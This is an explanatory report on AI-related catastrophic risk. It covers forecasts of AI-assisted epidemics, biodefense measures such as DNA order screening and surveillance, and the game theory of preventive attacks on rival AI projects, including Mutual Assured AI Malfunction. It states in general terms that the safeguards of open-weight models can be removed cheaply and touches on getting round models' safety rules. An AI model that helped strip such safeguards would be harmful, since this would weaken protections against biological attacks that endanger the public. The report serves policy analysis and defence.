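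The public record probably omits many attempts. The United States has had about eight known incidents involving the toxin ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intended to use it. If the record for epidemics is equally incomplete, the baseline could be several times too low. It could also be too high, since wanting to poison someone is very different from wanting to start an epidemic.

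### What other forecasters think

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, to review his model in early 2025. He advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts and let them give a final answer that differed from what the model calculated from their inputs. Their median estimate of the probability of an epidemic was 0.1% a year, rising to 0.6% in the assisted case, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. The experts expected AI to add less than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people in the assisted case was 350,000, about a third of his. Individual reviewers disagreed much more than these medians suggest, and on some inputs their 90% intervals did not overlap.

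A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then assuming that AI had reached one of 13 levels of ability by early 2026.

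The median expert's unconditional estimate of the yearly probability was 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of practical laboratory knowledge. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

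We can't conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts thought this level of AI was years away, so they were probably imagining systems that were also much better at everything else. The test was easier for AI than they expected, and the later laboratory trial suggests that a high-scoring AI helps a beginner less than the score implies.

Another answer suggests that the experts found it hard to connect abilities with risk. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than for a high score on a written test. The difference may be noise, but it is strange that the two medians are so close, because the first scenario should be far more alarming.

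The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have repeated the survey with the same people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, is the closest thing to a repeat. It asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the laboratory trial's results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the beginners with AI and 12% of those without it to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. Virologists were the least accurate, expecting 40% and 30%.

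The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Thirty kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had just learned that they had greatly overestimated AI's help, so this small change suggests that beginners' laboratory skills were not the main reason for their concern.

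They would react more strongly to a trial that showed a clear benefit. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance without the condition | With the condition | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | One to five people cause more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% | The assisted case |
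| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | The assisted case |
| Forecasting Research Institute | People cause more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | AI matches the best virology team |
| Parry and colleagues | People cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2–0.3% | 0.7% | AI makes beginners five times as successful |

The estimates are fairly close, but they describe different events. Righetti includes smaller epidemics, which should raise his figure, but counts only those caused by lone attackers, which should lower it. Parry and colleagues asked about "human-caused" outbreaks, which include laboratory accidents, so even an accurate forecast would not give the risk of an attack.

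### Whether the numbers deserve any trust

The similar answers do not confirm each other, because they are not independent. Righetti used the Forecasting Research Institute's survey when he chose several of his inputs, and he recruited his five superforecasters from among its participants. His reviewers also read a draft with his reasoning and estimates before they gave their own. He accepts that this may have anchored them, keeping their estimates too close to his.

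The follow-up by Parry and colleagues raises the same problem. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers. Some of the narrowing probably reflected learning, but people also move towards a group's opinion when they are unsure, and agreement reached that way is weak evidence of who was right.

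We cannot soon learn the yearly risk from experience either. If it is 0.1%, there is a 99% chance that the next ten years will pass without an epidemic of this kind. If it is 1%, the chance is still 90%. A decade without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Experts on nuclear power also estimate the probability of rare disasters, but they can observe how often pumps and valves fail, whereas nobody has comparable records of people trying to start epidemics.

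The assisted case also assumes more help from AI than any trial has shown. After seeing the first trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Even the 2030 figure is only about four percentage points above the internet group's 2025 result, while Righetti assumes a ten-point gain on a more complete task. But these forecasts could be too low, because the earlier panel expected AI's test scores to improve several years later than they did.

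Critics see all this as a reason not to publish such numbers, because a figure like 0.15% looks like a measurement. The best reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still make the same assumptions, only less visibly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that nobody had shown in detail how access to information through AI would lead to real-world harm, and urged researchers to build better models of the link. Righetti's model is a direct attempt to do so, though it often relies on judgement in place of the evidence that paper called for.

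Writing the assumptions down also helps people find where they disagree. Two people who only call the risk "low" or "serious" may never discover that they agree about AI but disagree about terrorists. Someone who thinks specialists are a tenth as likely to attack as Righetti assumes can change that one input and get a baseline of 0.05%. Someone who accepts everything except the assumption that AI would make people keener to try gets 0.7% in the assisted case instead of 1.1%. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute has put an interactive version of the model online for this purpose.

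The estimates are therefore most useful for comparisons, such as whether an AI that helps graduates is more worrying than one that helps specialists. As absolute probabilities, they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, they make it hard to defend very high or very low estimates of the risk. A yearly risk of 10% today would require far more willing attackers than anyone has found, and to put the risk at practically zero, one would have to be very confident about the motives of tens of thousands of capable people.

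### What the model leaves out

Righetti excludes states and organised groups, along with weapons that do not spread from person to person. States and groups would need a separate model, since multiplying a tiny rate of attempts by millions of people makes little sense for a few dozen governments. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at a given level of ability, which is fair as long as his estimate for lone attackers is not too high.

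The assisted case also assumes that nobody responds with better safeguards. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an estimate of 1.25% for a world where half of non-experts could make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required companies that make DNA to check customers and orders, and if the leading AI models stayed closed and resisted attempts to get round their safety rules. The lower estimate depends on keeping the models closed, which is difficult when open models are only a few months behind.

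Finally, Righetti bases the number of deaths on past epidemics, so he implicitly assumes that health authorities will detect and contain the next one about as well as they did before. Faster detection could reduce both the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of people it kills, even if AI helped attackers as much as it does in the assisted case.

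## Whether detection and response could keep pace with an outbreak

Health authorities have to hurry because infections keep multiplying while people design, test, manufacture and administer a vaccine. If 100 people have caught a new virus without anyone noticing, and infections double every five days, there will be 6,400 infections after 30 days. If the authorities detect the outbreak ten days sooner, they will find 1,600. At this rate, every ten-day delay quadruples the number of infections. A delay from day 20 to day 30 adds 4,800 infections, but the same delay two months later adds millions.

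### Why even a fast vaccine would need help

The first COVID-19 vaccines took about a year to develop, and international health organisations now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. If infections doubled every five days, 6,400 infections would become 6.7 billion in that time. A real epidemic would slow as people avoided each other and fewer remained to be infected, but much of the damage could still happen before anyone received a dose.

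The table shows how many infections there would be 100 days after detection if masks, isolation and similar measures slowed the spread from the day of detection.

| Infections double every | 1,600 infections at detection | 6,400 infections at detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.7 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 10 days | 1.6 million | 6.6 million |
| 20 days | 51,000 | 205,000 |

Slowing the outbreak's doubling time from five days to ten reduces the total about a thousandfold, while detecting the outbreak ten days earlier reduces it only fourfold. But early detection also helps slow the spread, because health workers can trace the contacts of 1,600 people much more easily than those of 6,400.

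Vaccination would begin only on the hundredth day. A country of 300 million people that gave three million doses a day would need another 100 days to give everyone one dose, and a dose usually takes a week or more to take effect.

### Several layers of defence

Since vaccines arrive late, other defences have to prevent an attack or slow the disease. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) proposes nine measures. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the checks on people who buy biological materials. Two are meant to detect signs of misuse while an attacker is still preparing. The other three are early warning, rapid outbreak response and attribution (working out who carried out an attack). Lead author Steph Guerra said in a RAND podcast (2026) that the strategy concerns pandemics at least ten times the scale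 of COVID-19, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths.

RAND wants several layers of defense partly because attackers differ. A lone attacker might give up if they can't get information or materials. A state could probably get both, so RAND would try to convince it that an attack would fail or be traced back to it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that public health preparedness is therefore a form of deterrence as well as a response. It might influence even an apocalyptic group, which would not fear punishment but would care whether its attack worked.

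The nine layers are not fully independent, because an AI advance that helped an attacker plan, design and hide an attack could weaken several of them at once. Some will also take years to build, and RAND thinks several would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone.

### Safeguards on AI models

AI developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use them, and reserve the models' strongest biological abilities for scientists they have vetted. AI makes monitoring much cheaper because it can screen far more conversations than human reviewers could. But AI screening can't reliably determine whether a qualified scientist means harm, which was the difficulty with the five cases Anthropic found among its own users. Activity that looks innocent to one company may look suspicious next to what other companies have seen, so RAND wants companies to share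 warning signs, which would require a system that no company can build by itself.

Safeguards on AI models are uneven in late 2026. Closed models differ widely in how many dangerous questions they refuse, and open-weight models are a bigger weakness. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found that they were about as capable as the leading models and that their safeguards could be removed easily and cheaply. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says it's unclear whether anyone will ever make safeguards that resist tampering. As of July, no US federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026).

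Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, doubts that stronger safeguards on the leading language models would prevent much. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), he argues that specialised design tools matter more than chatbots for bioengineering. That is a good objection about skilled people, but a weaker one about beginners, who have more to gain from a chatbot.

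### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker who has a genetic sequence on a computer still needs the physical DNA, so companies that make DNA to order can intervene even after the attacker has got help from an AI model. A supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to make the DNA.

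Screening of orders by DNA suppliers has mostly been voluntary. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. He is an executive at a DNA supplier and would benefit if his competitors had to bear the same costs, but the advantage of skipping screening also makes it unlikely that every supplier will screen voluntarily.

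NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stricter DNA screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every customer, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

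The policy replaces promises with outside testing, which is an improvement. But it takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide, and a future president could change the policy. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. One, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

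American rules may also have some effect abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep their access to the American market, even without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

AI could make screening better or worse. Software that predicts what a sequence does could recognise threats that are not on any list, while design tools could produce sequences that resemble nothing on the list. The Commission already considers comparison with known pathogens increasingly insufficient. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who campaign for screening, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. They add that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in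 which case they would work on something else.

### Wastewater, air and early warning

Doctors often notice an outbreak late, because the first patients may seem to have an ordinary illness and visit different hospitals. Laboratories can test wastewater for genetic material from viruses, including those shed by people who feel well and have not seen a doctor. Air samplers in airports and other busy buildings work similarly.

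AI can search this data for unusual patterns and compare it with hospital records and reports of sick animals. The Commission lists this among the investments it wants. AI cannot collect the samples, and a laboratory still has to confirm that an alarm is real. False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 1,000 sites each test once a day and the software raises a false alarm in one test out of 1,000, officials will get about one false alarm a day. They may then hesitate when an alarm is real and lose the days that surveillance was supposed to save.

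*The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response* (Lima, Lim and colleagues, 2024) estimated the benefit of environmental surveillance using a model based on COVID-19. In the model, surveillance reduced deaths in the first year of a new pandemic from 149 to 132 per 100,000 people, or about 11%. That would save about 56,000 lives in a country of 330 million. The net benefit was $1,620 per person, so surveillance looks like a good investment even if a pandemic is fairly unlikely.

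An 11% fall is much smaller than the fourfold difference in the example of undetected infections. One likely reason is that the example counts infections on the day of detection, while Lima and colleagues count deaths over a year. If nobody uses the extra ten days to slow the spread, almost the same epidemic happens ten days later.

### Masks and cleaner air

Unlike every other defence against an airborne disease, good masks, ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light work without anyone having to identify the virus first. Their effects also combine. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect two others, masks prevent 30% of infections, and cleaner indoor air independently prevents 30% of the rest. Each person then infects 0.98 others on average, and the epidemic slowly shrinks without a vaccine.

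AI adds little to physical defenses such as masks and air filtration. It might help engineers find better filter materials or decide which buildings to improve first, but factories still have to make the equipment and workers have to install it. Governments also have to do most of this work before an outbreak, because once one begins everyone tries to buy the same masks, as happened in 2020, when hospitals struggled to get them.

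The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2022) already had next-generation protective equipment and the suppression of pathogens in buildings on its agenda. Researchers have since begun to treat such measures against the most severe attacks as a subject in their own right, as in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025). These are probably the most neglected defences relative to their potential, perhaps because people don't see the epidemics that clean indoor air prevents.

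### Vaccines and treatments

AI has helped most with designing medicines. Many treatments use a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Kaelber writes that about one in a thousand designs for such proteins worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025, so a small team can now find a promising candidate with far fewer experiments. In August 2026, Axios reported that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 targets.

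But design was only one part of the wait for a COVID-19 vaccine. A trial has to run long enough to show whether a vaccine prevents disease or causes a rare side effect. AI can help plan trials, analyse the results and run factories more efficiently, but factories still need equipment and ingredients, and nurses still have to give the injections.

Preparation before an outbreak can shorten some of these stages. Kaelber thinks current AI can help people modify existing viruses but not invent entirely new ones. He therefore considers the ability to counter known viruses the cornerstone of defence. If he is right, vaccine developers can do much of their research in advance, though they might have to adjust a vaccine to match a modified virus. This is less reassuring if design tools keep improving as fast as they have in the last few years.

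Accounts of how ready the United States is in late 2026 conflict. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* describes the country's public health sector as hollowed out. The Department of Health and Human Services says it "remains fully equipped" and cites its handling of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and an Ebola emergency in Africa. Those responses are some evidence of competence, but neither required vaccinating hundreds of millions of people. A former senior official at the department told Axios that AI and biotechnology give the country a better chance than it had in 2020. Axios and the former official could both be right, since better tools do not replace the people who have left.

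Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a similar argument about priorities in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new American screening policy. She calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital readiness. That spending would have the practical advantage of also helping against natural epidemics, which are certain to keep happening.

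### How leaders fared in two exercises

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Munich Security Conference asked 14 senior leaders and experts to respond to a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, an extremist group with trained scientists had used AI tools to engineer the virus (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*).

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | Response |
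|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | Experts suspect a deliberate release; no effective vaccine or treatment exists |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | World Health Organization declares an emergency; AI speeds up vaccine development |
| 14 August 2027 | 857 million | 60 million | Vaccine distribution begins |

The organisers wrote the 60 million deaths into the scenario with the help of an epidemiological model, so the figure reflects their assumptions about the virus and the response and is not a prediction. A milder virus or a quicker vaccine would have produced far fewer deaths. The participants called the scenario plausible, but several also assumed that such an event was unlikely.

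In the first four weeks of the story, cases double about every ten days. If that rate had continued, there would have been about 47 million cases by the time a vaccine was ready, 100 days after detection. That is far fewer than the story's total of 857 million, but still a catastrophe, and the vaccine would have arrived after the ventilator shortages that began in the first stage.

The participants agreed that existing security arrangements were not equipped for the threat, and none favoured waiting to see what happened. They preferred managed access, which would let only approved users work with the most powerful biological AI tools. They thought screening the output of those tools was worthwhile but technically difficult, and one said the existing versions "aren't very good". Several worried that rushed measures might create a false sense of security.

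RAND's exercises were larger. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. The scenario begins when an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the US response to COVID-19 under President Biden, told Axios that his greatest fear was an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a financial interest.

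The RAND participants said their most important need was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their other recommendations depended on questions they could not settle, such as whether AI only makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

Neither exercise measured how well real institutions would perform. Participants did not have to deliver a vaccine or persuade an angry public to stay at home, and the organisers chose both the problem and who took part. Exercises are better at revealing which information and powers leaders would lack. One useful finding is that 119 people who made decisions in a simulated pandemic most wanted to have known about it sooner.

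### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In a 2025 RAND study summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. The summary compares biology to cybersecurity, where a defender has to repair every weakness because an attacker needs to find only one.

The comparison fits the period after a release better than the period before it. Before a release, the attacker has to succeed at every step, and a defender may need to stop only one. Once a contagious disease is spreading, defenders have to protect millions of people, and the disease can still spread through anyone they miss. This is a strong reason to fund prevention, even though it will never be perfect.

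One participant in the NTI exercise thought AI would most improve terrorists' ability to attack and states' ability to defend themselves, the latter through better disease surveillance and faster vaccine development. Kaelber is more optimistic. He expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they produce harm, because the peaceful uses are so valuable. Even if he is right about the order, a cure for one disease does not protect against another, and even the right medicine is of little use until there are enough doses.

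Over the next few years, attackers will probably gain more than defenders from each advance in AI. Attackers can use an open-weight model the day it is released, while defenders may need longer than the adaptation buffer to pass a law or build a surveillance network. This does not necessarily make an attack likely, because attackers start from a very low base and still have to do difficult laboratory work. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

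In the longer run, defenders have more money than attackers, more scientists and legal access to the best tools. Some of their work also lasts, since a school with clean air is safer in every later epidemic, whatever the virus, while an attacker who fails may have to start again. Better design tools could erode part of this advantage, particularly where defences depend on recognising known threats. Defenders also benefit only from what they have built, and the public usually loses interest in paying for it a few years after each epidemic ends.

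## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

Unlike an AI-assisted epidemic, a war over AI could start without anyone misusing the technology. If a government's leaders expected a rival's successful use of AI to leave their country much weaker in a few years, they might prefer to fight now. This would be a preventive attack, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker believes is imminent.

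A state would normally launch a preventive attack over AI only if a rival were close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or coalition could resist it. Its leaders would have to believe this while they could still act, and conclude that no promise of restraint was credible. They would also have to expect an attack to stop the rival, or delay it long enough to matter, with consequences they could accept.

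*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the usual reason for wanting the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, also gives a rival a reason to fight. The usual reason is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and states put their survival first, a state that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to fight before it ends. This doesn't show that the advantage is real, but people who believe in it have little reason to expect a rival to accept defeat quietly.

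### What a decisive advantage would require

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how much power artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give a state. Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, lists four abilities that enthusiasts have claimed for it:

- military and cyber power that no other state could defend against
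- defences that would make its owner safe from attack, even a large nuclear one
- economic growth fast enough to change the international distribution of power
- tools that could manipulate a rival's political system.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any of this would be decisive. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts that a monopoly on power would probably require a way around nuclear retaliation, which he calls a high bar. He thinks AI might provide several. James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks AI is unlikely to provide a reliable one.

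An economic lead might also be temporary. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes leads that fade as others catch up from leads that reinforce themselves. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so today's leads look temporary. An intelligence explosion in one country could change that by putting it years ahead of its rivals.

Even then, a lead in AI would not immediately give a state better weapons. Mueller assumes that governments would need more than a few years to bring AGI into their economies and armed forces. The delay would give a rival time to catch up or steal the technology, which makes an attack less necessary, but also more time to attack before the leader becomes too strong.

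### Why a promise might not prevent war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, Fearon argued that one reason rational states fight anyway is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no court can make it keep the promise once it is strong. For example, an American president could sincerely promise never to use AI to disarm China, and a later president could ignore the promise.

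Robert Powell worked out in 2006 when a shift in power is large enough to make peace impossible. Let B be the total value of what two states are competing for. M_D is what the declining state could expect from war now, M_R is what the rising state could expect from war now, and M_R′ is what the rising state could expect from war next year. The number δ, between 0 and 1, shows how much the states value next year compared with this year. No peaceful deal can satisfy both sides if

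δM_R′ − M_R > B − (M_R + M_D).

The left side is the bargaining power the rising state gains by waiting, and the right side is what a war now would destroy. The rising state will not accept less next year than it could get by fighting then, so the declining state can get at most B − δM_R′ from peace. The declining state fights if it would get more than that from a war now.

Suppose the two states are competing for benefits worth 10 points a year, and each year counts 90% as much as the one before, so all the years together are worth 100 points. If they fight now, the winner gets all these benefits permanently, but each side loses 10 points from the fighting. If the declining state has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 points to it and 40 − 10 = 30 points to the rising state, which together is 20 points less than the benefits are worth without a war.

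In the first case, the shift is small, and the rising state's chance of winning grows from 40% to 50% by next year. War next year would be worth 40 points to it, or 36 at today's value, compared with 30 for war now. It gains only 6 points by waiting, which is less than the 20 that war would destroy, so a deal is possible. The declining state can get up to 64 points from peace but only 50 from war.

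If the chance instead grows from 40% to 90%, war next year is worth 80 points to the rising state, or 72 at today's value. The rising state now gains 42 points by waiting. Even if it gave up everything this year, the declining state could expect at most 28 points from peace, so the declining state attacks. With these numbers, deals become impossible once the rising state's chance of winning next year passes about 66%.

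Nuclear weapons make peace easier because they make war more damaging. The last two rows of the table show what happens if each side now loses 30 points in a war.

| Case | Value of war now to the declining state | Most it can get from peace | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift; war costs each side 10 | 50 | 64 | Yes |
| Large shift; war costs each side 10 | 50 | 28 | No |
| Large shift; war costs each side 30 | 30 | 46 | Yes |
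| Large shift; war costs each side 30 now but would cost the rising state nothing next year | 30 | 19 | No |

In the last row, the declining state expects AI to protect its rival from retaliation. This is why fear of losing a nuclear deterrent is much more dangerous than fear of falling behind in AI generally.

In the model, both states know exactly how far power will shift, but nobody knows this about AI. The model also treats war as settling the dispute for good, whereas a raid on a few data centres might delay the rival by only months, after which the attacker would face the same choice again.

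### What leaders believe about AI

The risk of an attack depends on what leaders expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. This is Mueller's central argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A government could attack to prevent an advantage that AI would never have given its rival, or do nothing about a real one because it had dismissed AI as hype.

China's leaders might not see an attack as necessary. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies do the pioneering work, copy it through espionage and then try to put it to better use. An attack would interrupt the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China will probably follow American AI closely, and American companies are unlikely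 to be able to keep their progress secret. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence.

This scepticism could change quickly, and exercises give some idea of what would follow. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first favoured a more aggressive American response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is weak evidence about how real leaders would behave, because people in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their choices. But it suggests that leaders could respond to the same news very differently depending on whether they believe the advantage would last, which nobody can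 test in advance.

The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials can't prepare for powerful AI unless someone tells them how much it might change, but convincing them may also make an attack more attractive. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution because they could then learn about AI's power suddenly, during a crisis.

Sarah Kreps thinks the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. AI progress is harder to inspect than missiles because most of it is in code and data that companies keep private, so a cautious government assumes the worst. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster progress could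 be safer, as long as rivals can observe it. AGI might then help governments predict how others would react to their decisions.

Kreps makes a good case that ambiguity is dangerous, but her case for speed is weaker. A faster change gives governments less time to arrange the openness she assumes, and in Powell's model a large shift in power before the next chance to bargain makes a deal impossible. Companies are also less open than her argument requires, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings show. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, worries that speed will make companies and governments neglect safety, which would lead to accidents that a rival could also misread.

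### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of attack could itself keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligent AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

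The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply and, in the worst case, missile strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already close to this situation, and that it could be stable if governments maintained it carefully.

MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time, can stop it, and can convince its owner beforehand that they would. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal for RAND, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, later restated the main criticisms, including the lack of an obvious point at which to attack. AI improves gradually, without an event as clear as a nuclear launch. For example, AI took over a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026, but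 it isn't clear when this should have alarmed a foreign government, or how that government could have checked it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states should tell each other in advance which actions would lead to which responses. A small act of sabotage could then serve as a warning before anything worse. But Mueller points out that a rival can also learn from a precise red line how far it can safely go. It could make a great deal of progress just short of the line, then cross it once its opponent could no longer respond.

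Attacking is also difficult because a state can hide its AI work or rebuild it. The RAND researcher doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence about the other's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The three proponents want governments to make data centres more transparent to each other. That would make the threat of attack more believable, but a state has less reason to agree the more it has to hide. Large data centres are hard to conceal because they need so much electricity, whereas a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another building before an attack. Sabotage therefore seems more useful against a long training run than against an AI that already exists.

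An attack could also provoke retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to build AI facilities far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war. This might work if the victim cared mainly about casualties. But if it believed it had just lost its chance of a decisive advantage, it could be furious enough to retaliate even if few people died. States also have a reason to build valuable facilities near civilians instead. Mueller notes that this makes a threat to retaliate more believable, because an attack on the facilities would look more like an attack on the country.

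Secret sabotage carries less risk of retaliation, since the victim may not know whom to blame or even that an attack took place. For the same reason, it is a poor way to send a warning. The attacks that are easiest to hide probably also do the least damage.

These objections make MAIM doubtful as a way to stop a determined state, but they don't make sabotage unlikely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has a reason to sabotage its rival whether or not the rival cooperates, so both end up worse off. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse in these models. Shared dangers, such as AI that neither country can control, could make cooperation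 worthwhile.

Root's result depends on the payoffs he assigns to each choice, and nobody has measured the real ones. His finding that repetition makes matters worse is also surprising, because in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma repetition helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. Still, his conclusion that states will sabotage each other is believable, since they already spy on and hack each other constantly. They have done so for decades without bombing each other's laboratories, which suggests that sabotage need not lead to war.

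### Osirak and China's first bomb

Governments have faced a similar decision about nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France and had not yet started. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make a bomb. Every Israeli aircraft returned, and Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not strike back.

It is less clear whether the raid kept Iraq further from a bomb. Osirak would have been an awkward place to make one because French technicians and international inspectors were on the site. After the raid, Saddam Hussein's government put far more people and money into a secret uranium enrichment programme, much of which foreign intelligence agencies missed. The programme ended only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept inspections. The attack may have gained Israel some time, but it probably also made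 Iraq more determined to build a bomb and made its work harder to monitor.

Osirak was also an especially easy target because it was a single building that had taken years to construct and that Iraq could not replace without foreign help. A leading AI company works at many sites, and its most valuable knowledge is in software and in the heads of its researchers.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s. In July 1963, President Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about holding back the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and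 China tested its first bomb a month later.

In Powell's terms, the advisers expected a small shift in power and a damaging war. They were also right to distrust their information. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but learned from its fallout that it used enriched uranium. A strike might therefore have missed an essential part of the programme.

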